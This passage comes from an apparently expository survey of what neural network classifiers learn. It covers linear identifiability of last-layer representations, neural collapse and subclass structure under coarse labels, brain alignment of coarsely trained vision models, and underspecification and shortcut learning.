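Several years before Zhou and Klindt's theorem, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) applied the step with the logarithms to a pair of networks in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Suppose two networks have last layers of the same width M and give the same probabilities for every input. If the differences between the readout's rows span the whole layer in both networks (the diversity condition), then an invertible linear map turns one last layer into the other. With K classes, this condition requires K to be at least M + 1, which is the K − 1 bound again, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet doesn't meet it.

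Roeder and colleagues assume nothing about how the data arise, so their theorem can't show that either network represents the position of an object, or any other latent. It shows only that the two networks must represent the same things, up to a linear map. To test the theorem, they trained two networks with two-unit last layers to sort points in a plane into 18 classes. They measured similarity by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that best align two representations. The mean correlation is 1 if the representations are linear maps of each other and 0 if they are unrelated. It rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

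*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirements that the layers have equal widths and that the readouts span them. Two networks with the same outputs then need to agree, up to a linear map, only on the part of each layer that affects the outputs. For example, a three-unit layer whose readout uses only a plane can be equivalent to a two-unit layer, regardless of its activations along the remaining direction. The free term v(z) appears here as a difference between the two networks in the part of the layer that doesn't affect the outputs.

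Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, connect the last layer to the latents by making assumptions about the data. Cross-entropy is another name for the logarithmic loss. They place the latents of each photograph on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, where each class c has a centre v_c. All classes are equally common, and the latents of each class scatter around its centre according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere, with density

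p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z)

A larger κ means tighter clusters. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class:

p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σₖ exp(κ v_k·z)

This is the log-linear form, with κv_c as the weights for class c. Reizinger and colleagues also assume that the last layer has exactly d units and that the differences between class centres span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes. Under these assumptions, every optimal network represents all the latents linearly, with no free term.

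This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the centres differ in every direction, then every latent direction changes the odds between some pair of classes. The model therefore includes no latent like a coat colour that leaves the label unchanged, so we can't use it to determine whether labels force a network to represent one. Zhou and Klindt allow for irrelevant latents, and their theorem's guarantee covers only the n′ directions on which the labels depend.

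In simulations that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, with five latents and 100 classes, a linear map from the last layer explained 99.8% of the variation in the latents. With 20 latents, it explained 82.1%. With five latents but tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), it explained 65.5%. The theorem holds for all three settings, so the shortfall comes from finite data and imperfect training.

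Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in artificial images, then tested whether linear decoders could read other properties from the last layer. One dataset, dSprites, contains drawings of a square, an ellipse or a heart at different positions and sizes. Horizontal positions decoded from a convolutional network had a correlation of 0.99 with the true positions, although decoding from raw pixels already gave 0.92. In Shapes 3D, a set of rendered objects, the correlation for object size was 0.99 from the network and 0.21 from the pixels.

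These results support the theorem less than they might seem to, because they show what training produced, which is more than the labels required. Three shape labels fix at most two directions, and a shape's label doesn't depend on its position, so a perfect fit doesn't require the last layer to represent position. That layer had 512 units, which left plenty of room for v(z), and it came to represent position because of the images, the architecture and the course of training.

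For real photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet pictures that people have annotated with properties such as unusual brightness. Linear classifiers could predict most of these properties from the last hidden layer of trained networks significantly better than chance. They could also predict some, including brightness, from raw pixels or untrained networks.

### Labels that are not log-linear

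If the labels have some other form, most of the derivation still goes through. Let s(z) be the centred logarithms of the true class probabilities. A perfect fit requires

Uh(z) = s(z)

as long as no probability is exactly zero. The last layer must represent the label probabilities, but it need not represent any latent linearly. Suppose that "animal" is most likely for objects of medium size, with log-odds of 4 − z₁². An object that is one unit too small and one that is one unit too large then both have log-odds of 3. An optimal network needs to represent z₁² but can discard the sign of z₁, so it may be impossible to tell from the last layer whether the object was small or large.

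The idea of a "true" latent is also problematic, because we could describe the same photographs using t = z₁³ in place of z₁, with a correspondingly different g. Log-odds of 2z₁ + z₂ would become 2∛t + z₂, which is not linear in t. The photographs, labels and optimal networks would be the same, but we would now say that the network represents a latent nonlinearly. The data alone give no reason to prefer either description. Choosing between them requires an assumption, such as log-linear labels or a particular distribution around each class centre. Without such an assumption, the theorem is a result about the probabilities of the labels and not about the causes of the image.

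Completely certain labels cause a different difficulty, because no network can attain the lowest possible loss on them. If every photograph of a dog has the label "animal" with probability 1, the true log-odds are infinite, so a network that already classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss further by doubling its readout. Zhou and Klindt assume that training finds a global minimum, which doesn't exist in this case. Prolonged training on such labels often shrinks each class towards a single point in the last layer, a pattern known as neural collapse.

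### Earlier layers

The theorem concerns the last layer because the readout from that layer is linear. Earlier layers must also preserve the label probabilities, since later layers have no other source of information about the photograph. But earlier layers can encode these probabilities in any form the remaining layers can decode.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that the models' last hidden layers were much closer to being linear maps of one another than their earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although its conditions did not strictly hold, because the models differed in width and did not have identical outputs.

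### Networks that fit almost perfectly

No real network has unlimited data or reaches an exact optimum. This limits the theorem's usefulness, because a small error in the probabilities can accompany a large departure from a linear representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues) proves that two networks can have output probabilities with an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them while their last layers remain far from being linear maps of each other.

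Their construction gives each class a readout vector of the same length and places the activations for its images in a cluster near that vector. A second network has the same arrangement, except that the classes have swapped places. "Truck" might sit between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. If the readout vectors are long, both networks assign almost all the probability to the correct class, so their outputs are nearly identical. Lengthening the vectors makes the outputs even more similar without moving the clusters.

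Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. As the length of the readout vectors grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the last layers never rose above 0.001.

This doesn't contradict the exact theorem, which uses the ratios between all class probabilities, including very small ones. Suppose that two networks see a photograph of a dog:

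| Class | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Cat | 0.000199 | 0.000001 |
| Truck | 0.000001 | 0.000199 |

The KL divergence between these outputs is only about 0.001, because it weights each class by its probability. But the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "cat" and "truck" is 5.3 in one network and −5.3 in the other, so their last layers must differ substantially. A small loss is therefore weak evidence about the geometry of the last layer when most classes have negligible probability. Nielsen and colleagues also show that if every training input has just one label, two networks can have losses arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations.

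They found a milder case in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two networks with the same architecture and two-unit last layers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their last layers was only 0.55. Some class clusters had changed places, much as in the proof. Nielsen and colleagues describe the two output distributions as close, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large given that uniform guessing among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The experiment therefore shows that networks with nearly equal losses can have different representations, while the evidence that this can happen with nearly equal outputs comes from the proof and the simulation.

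A proof that such networks exist also doesn't show that training usually finds them. In simulations with points in a plane, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to twenty networks at each of several widths. Wider networks had more similar output distributions, by a measure that takes unlikely classes into account, and more similar representations.

A stricter notion of closeness restores the link between outputs and representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the networks' centred scores, or logits, instead of their probabilities. They prove that if the average squared distance between the scores is small enough, the last layers must be close to linear maps of each other. A small KL divergence also limits the distance between the scores if every class probability stays above some minimum τ in both networks:

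squared logit distance ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 1,000 classes, τ can't exceed 0.001, so the factor in brackets is at least 190,000. Even in that best case, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.000005 for this bound to guarantee a squared distance below 1. Real classifiers often give some classes much smaller probabilities, which weakens the guarantee further. A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the networks has such a minimum.

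The choice between these measures matters in practice for distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained one student to minimise the KL divergence from its teacher and another to match the teacher's logits. On images with annotated attributes, the student that matched logits kept the attributes linearly separable, as they were in the teacher, but linear probes for them had very low accuracy in the student trained on KL divergence.

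## What networks learn from coarse labels

Suppose we train a network to separate animals from vehicles, and the animals include dogs, horses and frogs. The network can fit these labels perfectly whether or not its last layer distinguishes dogs from horses, so the outcome depends on training. Some experiments suggest that the differences between kinds within a class nearly disappear from the last layer, while in others researchers have recovered the kinds almost perfectly. The similarity of the kinds within a class explains much of this disagreement.

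### Neural collapse

Engineers usually keep training a classifier after it gets every training image right. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in 480 networks across three architectures and seven image datasets. They found a common pattern in the last layer and named it neural collapse. The activations for each class cluster more and more tightly around their average. The class averages move to equal distances from the overall centre and spread as far apart as possible. The rows of the readout line up with these averages, so the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.

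With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). For two classes the limit is −1, so the averages for "animal" and "vehicle" point in opposite directions. For five classes it is −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees.

If the bunching ever finished, every animal photograph would produce the same activations at that layer, and no probe could distinguish a dog from a horse there. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trace this prediction to a simplified theory in which training can set each image's last-layer activations freely. Under that assumption, the best activations for an image depend only on its label, so they are the same for every animal.

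Real networks do not fully collapse the representations of each class to a single point. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them is about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Collapse on the training images also does not always extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not appear on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

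Subclasses can remain easy to separate even when the variance within a class is tiny compared with the variance between classes. Suppose the averages for animals and vehicles are 10 units apart, while dogs and horses form two clusters 0.01 apart, each 0.001 wide. The variance within the animal class is then about a millionth of the variance between classes, which looks like complete collapse. But the gap between dogs and horses is ten times the width of either cluster, so a probe can tell them apart by giving that direction a large weight.

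### Recovering merged classes

Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden structure by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no training errors. By the usual measures, the last layer had collapsed into five clusters. But within each cluster, images of the same original class were still closer to one another than to images of the partner class. The grouping by original class also emerged earlier in training than the grouping by merged label.

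To find out how much of the original labelling could be recovered, they took the last-layer activations for each merged class and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two. They trained a linear classifier on the original activations to predict the resulting ten clusters, and matched the clusters to the ten class names in the way that gave the highest score. The classifier was right on more than 93% of new images, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

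The procedure used the fact that each merged class contained two of the original classes. Apart from that, the network and the clustering had only the images and the five labels, which carry at most 2.3 bits per image, compared with 3.3 for ten labels. The subclusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

The pairs came from the order in which the dataset lists its classes, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly shuffled classes and saw the same pattern of distances. Random merging makes the original classes easier to separate, because it can group things that look nothing alike, such as airplanes and dogs. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, has 100 classes grouped into 20 natural superclasses of five. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on these superclasses, the last layer separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains,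 but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When they merged the 100 classes into 20 at random, the network separated the original classes much better.

The architecture matters too. DenseNet, another convolutional network, behaved like ResNet, but VGG, an older design, collapsed the paired classes from early in training. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for the difference, but it shows that the images alone do not guarantee subclass structure in the last layer.

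They also proved that subclasses can separate in a small network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four clusters with centres at right angles to one another, and each label covers two clusters. A unit's response to a cluster changes at a rate proportional to the square of its current value, in the direction that favours the correct label. So if a unit starts with a positive response to one "animal" cluster and a negative response to the other, the first response grows while the second shrinks towards zero. Enough units start this way for the two clusters to end up far apart, even though no label distinguishes them. The proof covers a limited number of steps, while the activations are still small, so it explains how the separation arises but not why it would survive a long collapse.

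Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same dependence on similarity in ordinary photographs in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. They trained networks on 13 broad ImageNet categories, each containing four original classes, and clustered the activations within each category. The clusters matched the original classes only weakly. The match was much better when they assigned the original classes to the 13 categories at random, in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In VGG-16, the match was best at the first fully connected layer near the output and weakened after it, so testing only the last layer can understate how well a network separates the original classes.

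Nguyen and Kornblith also compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The runs matched the true subclasses about equally well but often grouped different images together. Clusters were much more consistent across runs in the late layers of networks trained on the shuffled categories. So with natural categories, a good part of the structure within a class depends on the random starting point.

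### When a shared feature is enough

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of why natural categories give weaker subclass structure. In the paper's model, an image consists of many patches. Some patches contain a common feature shared by the whole class, such as an animal's fur. About as many contain a feature specific to the subclass, such as the shape of a dog's muzzle. The rest are noise. A network with random starting weights has a few units that happen to respond to each feature, and at first it responds to common and specific features about equally.

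The difference comes from how often each feature appears. Suppose there are 1,000 animal photographs, 100 each of ten kinds. All 1,000 have a patch of fur, but only 100 have a dog's muzzle. Since each training step averages over the photographs, the fur detector receives about ten times as large an update as the muzzle detector. With k equally common subclasses,

growth of common detector ≈ k × growth of subclass detector

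Both detectors grow until the network classifies the training images confidently, when the errors, and so the updates, become small. If the fur response levels off at 5, the muzzle response is about 0.5 with ten kinds and 0.05 with a hundred. Hong and colleagues prove that with enough subclasses, the response to subclass features shrinks towards zero. The network can still classify typical images, but it often fails on those that lack the common feature, such as an animal photographed from an odd angle.

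Labels for each subclass remove the imbalance. Among the images labelled "dog", the muzzle is as common as the fur, so the two detectors for that label grow at similar rates. Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained with these labels classifies both typical and unusual images almost perfectly, even when it is tested only on the broad class.

This theory can be right about natural categories without contradicting the CIFAR-10 experiment. Bicycles and motorcycles, which form a natural category, share wheels, frames and handlebars. Airplanes and dogs have no obvious common feature that also distinguishes them from the other pairs, so the network has to detect each separately to predict the merged label. Even if they did share a feature, the growth rates would differ only by a factor of two, because each merged class contains two kinds.

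The theory also depends on strong simplifications. The network has two layers and fixed readout weights, the features are orthogonal, and every training image contains the common feature. If even a few training images lacked it, the network would keep making errors on them, and those errors would strengthen the subclass detectors. Hong and colleagues suggest that networks trained on realistic amounts of data may overfit before the detectors strengthen much.

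Their experiments support a moderate version of the claim. They trained networks on labels from different levels of the biological hierarchy in iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, and then fine-tuned them to sort the same photographs into 11 broad groups. The error on new photographs fell as the initial labels became finer, up to about 1,000 classes, and then rose again. Initial training on random class labels gave the worst results, so more classes help only if they follow some visible difference.

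Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, examine when fine labels help with a coarse task. They begin by splitting the loss:

fine loss = coarse loss + loss within the coarse class

If a network gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck", the fine loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The network gives "animal" a total probability of 0.9, so the coarse loss is 0.11. The other 0.40 is the loss for confusing dogs with cats, which training on coarse labels would ignore.

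Whether reducing this second part helps depends on what Pirovano and colleagues call boundary redundancy. A network doesn't need the boundary between cats and dogs to separate animals from vehicles, so that boundary is redundant. If the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network needs most of the fine boundaries anyway. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, fine labels never improved accuracy on a grouping with high redundancy and consistently improved it on one with low redundancy. At intermediate redundancy, they helped when there were few training images relative to the number of weights and hurt when there were many. This pattern partly reversed in AlexNet, a much larger network. Pirovano and colleagues have no general way to measure redundancy in real images.

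Their results concern accuracy on the coarse task, not how much information a representation contains. The groupings with low redundancy resemble the random merges, in which networks trained only on coarse labels learned to separate the subclasses.

### Eight classes and the visual brain

The studies described so far tested whether a network keeps particular subclasses apart. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) instead asked whether networks trained on coarse labels organise images the way people and monkeys do.

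To vary how coarse the labels were, they generated them from the representations of an already trained network, such as AlexNet or CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They first found the principal components of the representations, the directions along which the images vary most. Splitting the images at the median of the first component gave two classes. Adding a split along the second gave four, and six splits gave 64. Each label therefore records whether an image is above or below the median on each of up to six components.

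Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random starting weights on about a million ImageNet photographs. The main design resembled AlexNet, with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Within each design, only the labels and the readout size changed. For comparison, they trained the same network on the standard 1,000 classes.

They compared the networks with three sets of measurements:

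| Source | What researchers measured | Images or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people | Brain activity in an fMRI scanner | 907 natural scenes that all eight saw |
| Two macaques | Electrical activity in visual cortex | 5,000 object images |
| About 12,000 people | 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three objects | 1,854 kinds of object |

A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with brain cells, so Mehta and Bonner compared patterns of similarity. They ranked every pair of images by how much the network's activations differed and again by how much the brain's responses differed, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used separate images to select each network's best layer.

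Networks trained on as few as eight classes, or 3 bits per image, agreed with higher visual areas in both humans and macaques at least as closely as the network trained on 1,000 classes. They agreed much more closely than that network with human similarity judgments. The best of them also agreed with those judgments more closely than every pretrained model Mehta and Bonner tested, including CLIP and the large self-supervised model DINOv3. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer gave similar results when trained from scratch on the same coarse labels.

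By the K − 1 bound, eight classes can fix at most seven directions in the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units in the main network. But the choice of classes matters a great deal. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same median splits to raw pixels, which vary mostly in brightness and colour, the trained networks agreed with higher visual areas less than an untrained network did. These labels carried as many bits as the others, but training on them evidently organised the images in an unhelpful way.

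One objection to the main result is that the coarse labels come from CLIP, which had already learned from a huge collection of images and text. CLIP's principal components reflect what it learned, and the first separates natural objects from manufactured ones. A label based on CLIP supplies at most 3 bits about each photograph, but the rule that assigns the label depends on everything CLIP learned about which photographs belong together. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the bit count limits the label and not the knowledge used to assign it.

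The researchers tried two kinds of labels that don't come from a trained network's representations. For the first, they sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories by whether the object is natural or manufactured, whether it is small enough to hold in a hand, and whether it is usually found indoors or outdoors. A language model answered these questions from the category names, and the researchers corrected its answers. The network trained on the resulting eight classes fit human visual cortex data as well as the 1,000-class network did and fit similarity judgments better, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on eight CLIP-based classes.

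The second kind of label came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained on these labels needed more classes than the first kind to beat the 1,000-class network. They did so on similarity judgments with 10 or more classes, but on the visual cortex comparison only with 57. Each setting had one trained network.

The controls show that coarse labels can work without a pretrained network's representations, but the controls still rely on some prior knowledge. Mehta and Bonner chose the three questions because earlier research had found that higher visual cortex is organised around the same distinctions, and WordNet records distinctions that people make in language. In every successful case, the coarse labels came from a classification that already grouped images sensibly.

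### Similarity judgments and fine detail

A high score on these comparisons doesn't mean that a representation retains much detail. For example, people comparing a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck might rate the difference between dog and wolf as 0.2, between car and truck as 0.3, and between either animal and either vehicle as 0.9. A network that represents all animals identically and all vehicles identically would give differences of 0, 0 and 1. It wouldn't distinguish dogs from wolves, but the rank correlation between its differences and the human ratings would be 0.98.

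The human judgments have a similar structure, with strong divisions between broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. Mehta and Bonner also averaged each network's activations over all the photographs of an object before comparing them with these judgments, which removes most information about pose, lighting and individual differences. They report that the eight-class network matched the judgments better than the 1,000-class network for all ten broad groups they examined. But each object's score reflects its similarity to all other objects, most of which are outside its group, so this result is weak evidence about distinctions within a group.

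Part of the coarse networks' advantage seems to come from which features they represent most strongly. The similarity analysis weights each direction in a layer by how strongly the network represents it. Mehta and Bonner also fitted linear models that could reweight the activations to predict each point in the brain scans. By that measure, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes and matched it only with 32. The 1,000-class network therefore contained useful information that its raw similarities partly obscured.

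Networks trained on coarse labels do less well on tests of fine detail. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) describes networks trained on ImageNet with only 11 broad classes. The test was whether an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same one of the 1,000 original classes. These networks did worse than a self-supervised network trained to tell individual images apart, which succeeded 42.8% of the time. Training on both signals raised this to 51.4%, so the coarse labels did add something the images alone had not.

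Nguyen and Kornblith found that how much coarse labels hurt depends on the later task. They used networks trained on broad or fine ImageNet labels to cluster photographs from other collections. Fine labels improved the clusters only slightly for types of flower and for land use in aerial photographs, but greatly for breeds of cat and dog, many of which were among the fine labels in training.

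## Why equally accurate models can rely on different features

When every animal in the training photographs stands on grass, testing the network on more photographs from the same collection won't reveal whether it detects the animal or the grass. We would need to test it on a photograph of an animal on a beach, or of an empty lawn.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may give very different answers in other domains. An agent trained on rewards can learn the wrong goal for the same reason. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, relate underspecification to the older idea of a Rashomon set, which contains every model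 of a given kind whose loss falls below some threshold. Membership depends only on the loss, so the set can include both a model that detects animals and one that detects grass.

Underspecification differs from a mismatch between training and deployment data. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate such a mismatch with a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs didn't contain. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink, so we would expect all well-trained models to fail in the same way on photographs without it. In an underspecified problem, some equally accurate models may use the right feature, but the data don't ensure that training returns one of them.

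### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose that x₂ always equals 3x₁ in the training data, and that the target equals x₁. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which on these data is (w₁ + 3w₂)x₁. Every pair of weights with

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

fits perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only x₁, and (0, ⅓) uses only x₂.

Gradient descent ends at one particular pair. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of the input, and every input here is a multiple of (1, 3). From a start at (0, 0), the weights can only move along the line through (1, 3), and they reach a perfect fit at (0.1, 0.3). This is also the perfect fit with the smallest weights, measured by their distance from zero. The prediction is then

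0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₁

so 90% of it comes from x₂. Nothing goes wrong until the features come apart. If the target is still x₁, the three models give these predictions:

| Weights | x = (1, 3), target 1 | x = (1, 0), target 1 | x = (0, 3), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, ⅓) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient descent reaches a different model when it starts from different weights. Starting from (0.9, 0), it ends at (0.91, 0.03), where only 9% of the prediction comes from x₂. Training never changes the component of the starting weights perpendicular to (1, 3), because no example produces a gradient in that direction.

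The choice of units also affects how much each feature contributes. If we measure x₂ in units nine times as large, so that x₂ = x₁/3, the data contain the same information, but training from zero leads to weights of (0.9, 0.3), and x₂ contributes 10% of the prediction instead of 90%.

In genetics, many variants occur in clusters whose members almost always appear together, so a model can use any one variant from a cluster to predict a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from these clusters. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

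### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can list all the equally good solutions for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing little except the random seed, and stress-tested the resulting models on unusual inputs. They used ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network that had learned from a much bigger image collection before they trained it on ImageNet. One stress test used severely corrupted ImageNet photographs. Another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

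| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones well.

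These differences are small compared with the overall drop in accuracy. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell by 56 points, while the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Most of the failure was common to all the models, but the training data may still allow a solution that avoids it. In the two-feature example, every run that starts at zero relies on x₂, even though a perfect fit without x₂ exists. Changing the seed reveals only solutions that ordinary training tends to reach, so D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative.

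They found similar variation in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten models differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on 287 photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test photographs, and the difference in sample size didn't easily explain this (p = 0.007). The evidence from a skin condition classifier was weaker. Accuracy varied more between models than chance would suggest for only one of the four skin types they checked (p = 0.03).

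Later researchers built tasks that let them tell which rule each model had learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind.

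Li and colleagues then tested strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. One group of models rejected nearly all of them and another accepted nearly all of them. A third, smaller group judged these strings by their first symbol, although the same models didn't follow that rule on familiar strings. Random seed, depth and weight decay all affected which rule a model learned. One-layer models never learned nesting. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting but three-layer models more likely to count.

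Other training settings also affect how much models differ. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, found that lower learning rates and larger batches made separately trained networks more alike in their activations and predictions. The solution they share is not necessarily better, since *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that high learning rates make networks rely less on misleading features.

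### Which feature wins

A shortcut, such as the grass, is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. Networks often rely on shortcuts because shortcuts are easy to detect, and may not use a harder feature at all.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by joining pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of an automobile, and the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. After training, they shuffled one half at a time between images. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference. They call this reliance on the simpler feature "simplicity bias", and count a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes.

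A network might still represent the vehicle without using it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed for unused features in networks trained on images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, a linear probe could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured shape. The order of preference matched how easily a probe could read each feature from an untrained network, so the architecture already favoured some features before any training on labels.

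Simplicity bias can lead networks to rely on an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label more accurately. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on strings of ones and zeros in which an easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and a harder one matched it 90% of the time. The networks relied mainly on the easy feature, though having only 256 training examples may have made the harder rule especially difficult to learn.

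Size also makes a feature easier to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts because they often cover more of a photograph than the object does. When Hermann and colleagues made the background smaller or removed its colour, networks became better at recognising birds in unusual places.

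The two-feature example makes linear models look more sensitive to scale than they usually are. The example has no noise, so neither feature predicts better than the other. Hermann and colleagues gave each feature its own noise, which makes one combination of the features the best, and linear models came close to it regardless of scale. Networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer still relied too much on the larger feature, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

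Frequency has an effect even in linear networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data that fall into clusters. Suppose we have equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each are on their usual background. That gives two clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, one unit from the origin, the best linear fit gives the direction of each centre a weight of size

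π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. The speed at which the network learns that direction is proportional to σ² + π.

With σ² = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for the common clusters and 0.20 for the rare ones, and the network learns the common directions 4.6 times as fast. After training, it misclassifies about 1.5% of birds on their usual background and 30% of birds on the other. More training won't fix this, because these weights are already the best linear fit. If the clusters were extremely tight, all four weights would be close to 1.

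Features that a network learns early tend to keep their advantage, because the training updates shrink once most answers are correct. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a stronger result for a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a simpler feature also tends to predict it. The network learns the simpler feature first, and that feature eventually suppresses the one that determines the label.

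Features learned early can dominate a representation even when the labels also require others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report both an easy and a hard feature without errors. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Starting training with the hard feature reduced the gap but didn't close it.

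### Training models that must differ

Models trained in the ordinary way tend to learn the same shortcut each time, so Teney and colleagues train several models at once and penalise similarity between their input gradients. A model's input gradient measures how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. For every pair of models, the penalty is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their gradients. It is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

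Models trained with only this penalty satisfied it by relying on different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that wouldn't occur in natural images, using unlabelled examples to estimate which changes those were.

They tested the method on images with four tiles, each of which was enough to determine the label. An ordinary network used only the tile with a handwritten digit. It was 99.8% accurate when that tile was informative and close to chance when only one of the others was. With eight models and some fine-tuning, the best model for each tile had an average accuracy of 84.8%, close to the 85.5% they got by training on the test conditions directly. However, the unlabelled examples included the test images, in which the tiles no longer agreed, so the method had information about how the features could disagree that might not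 be available in a real application.

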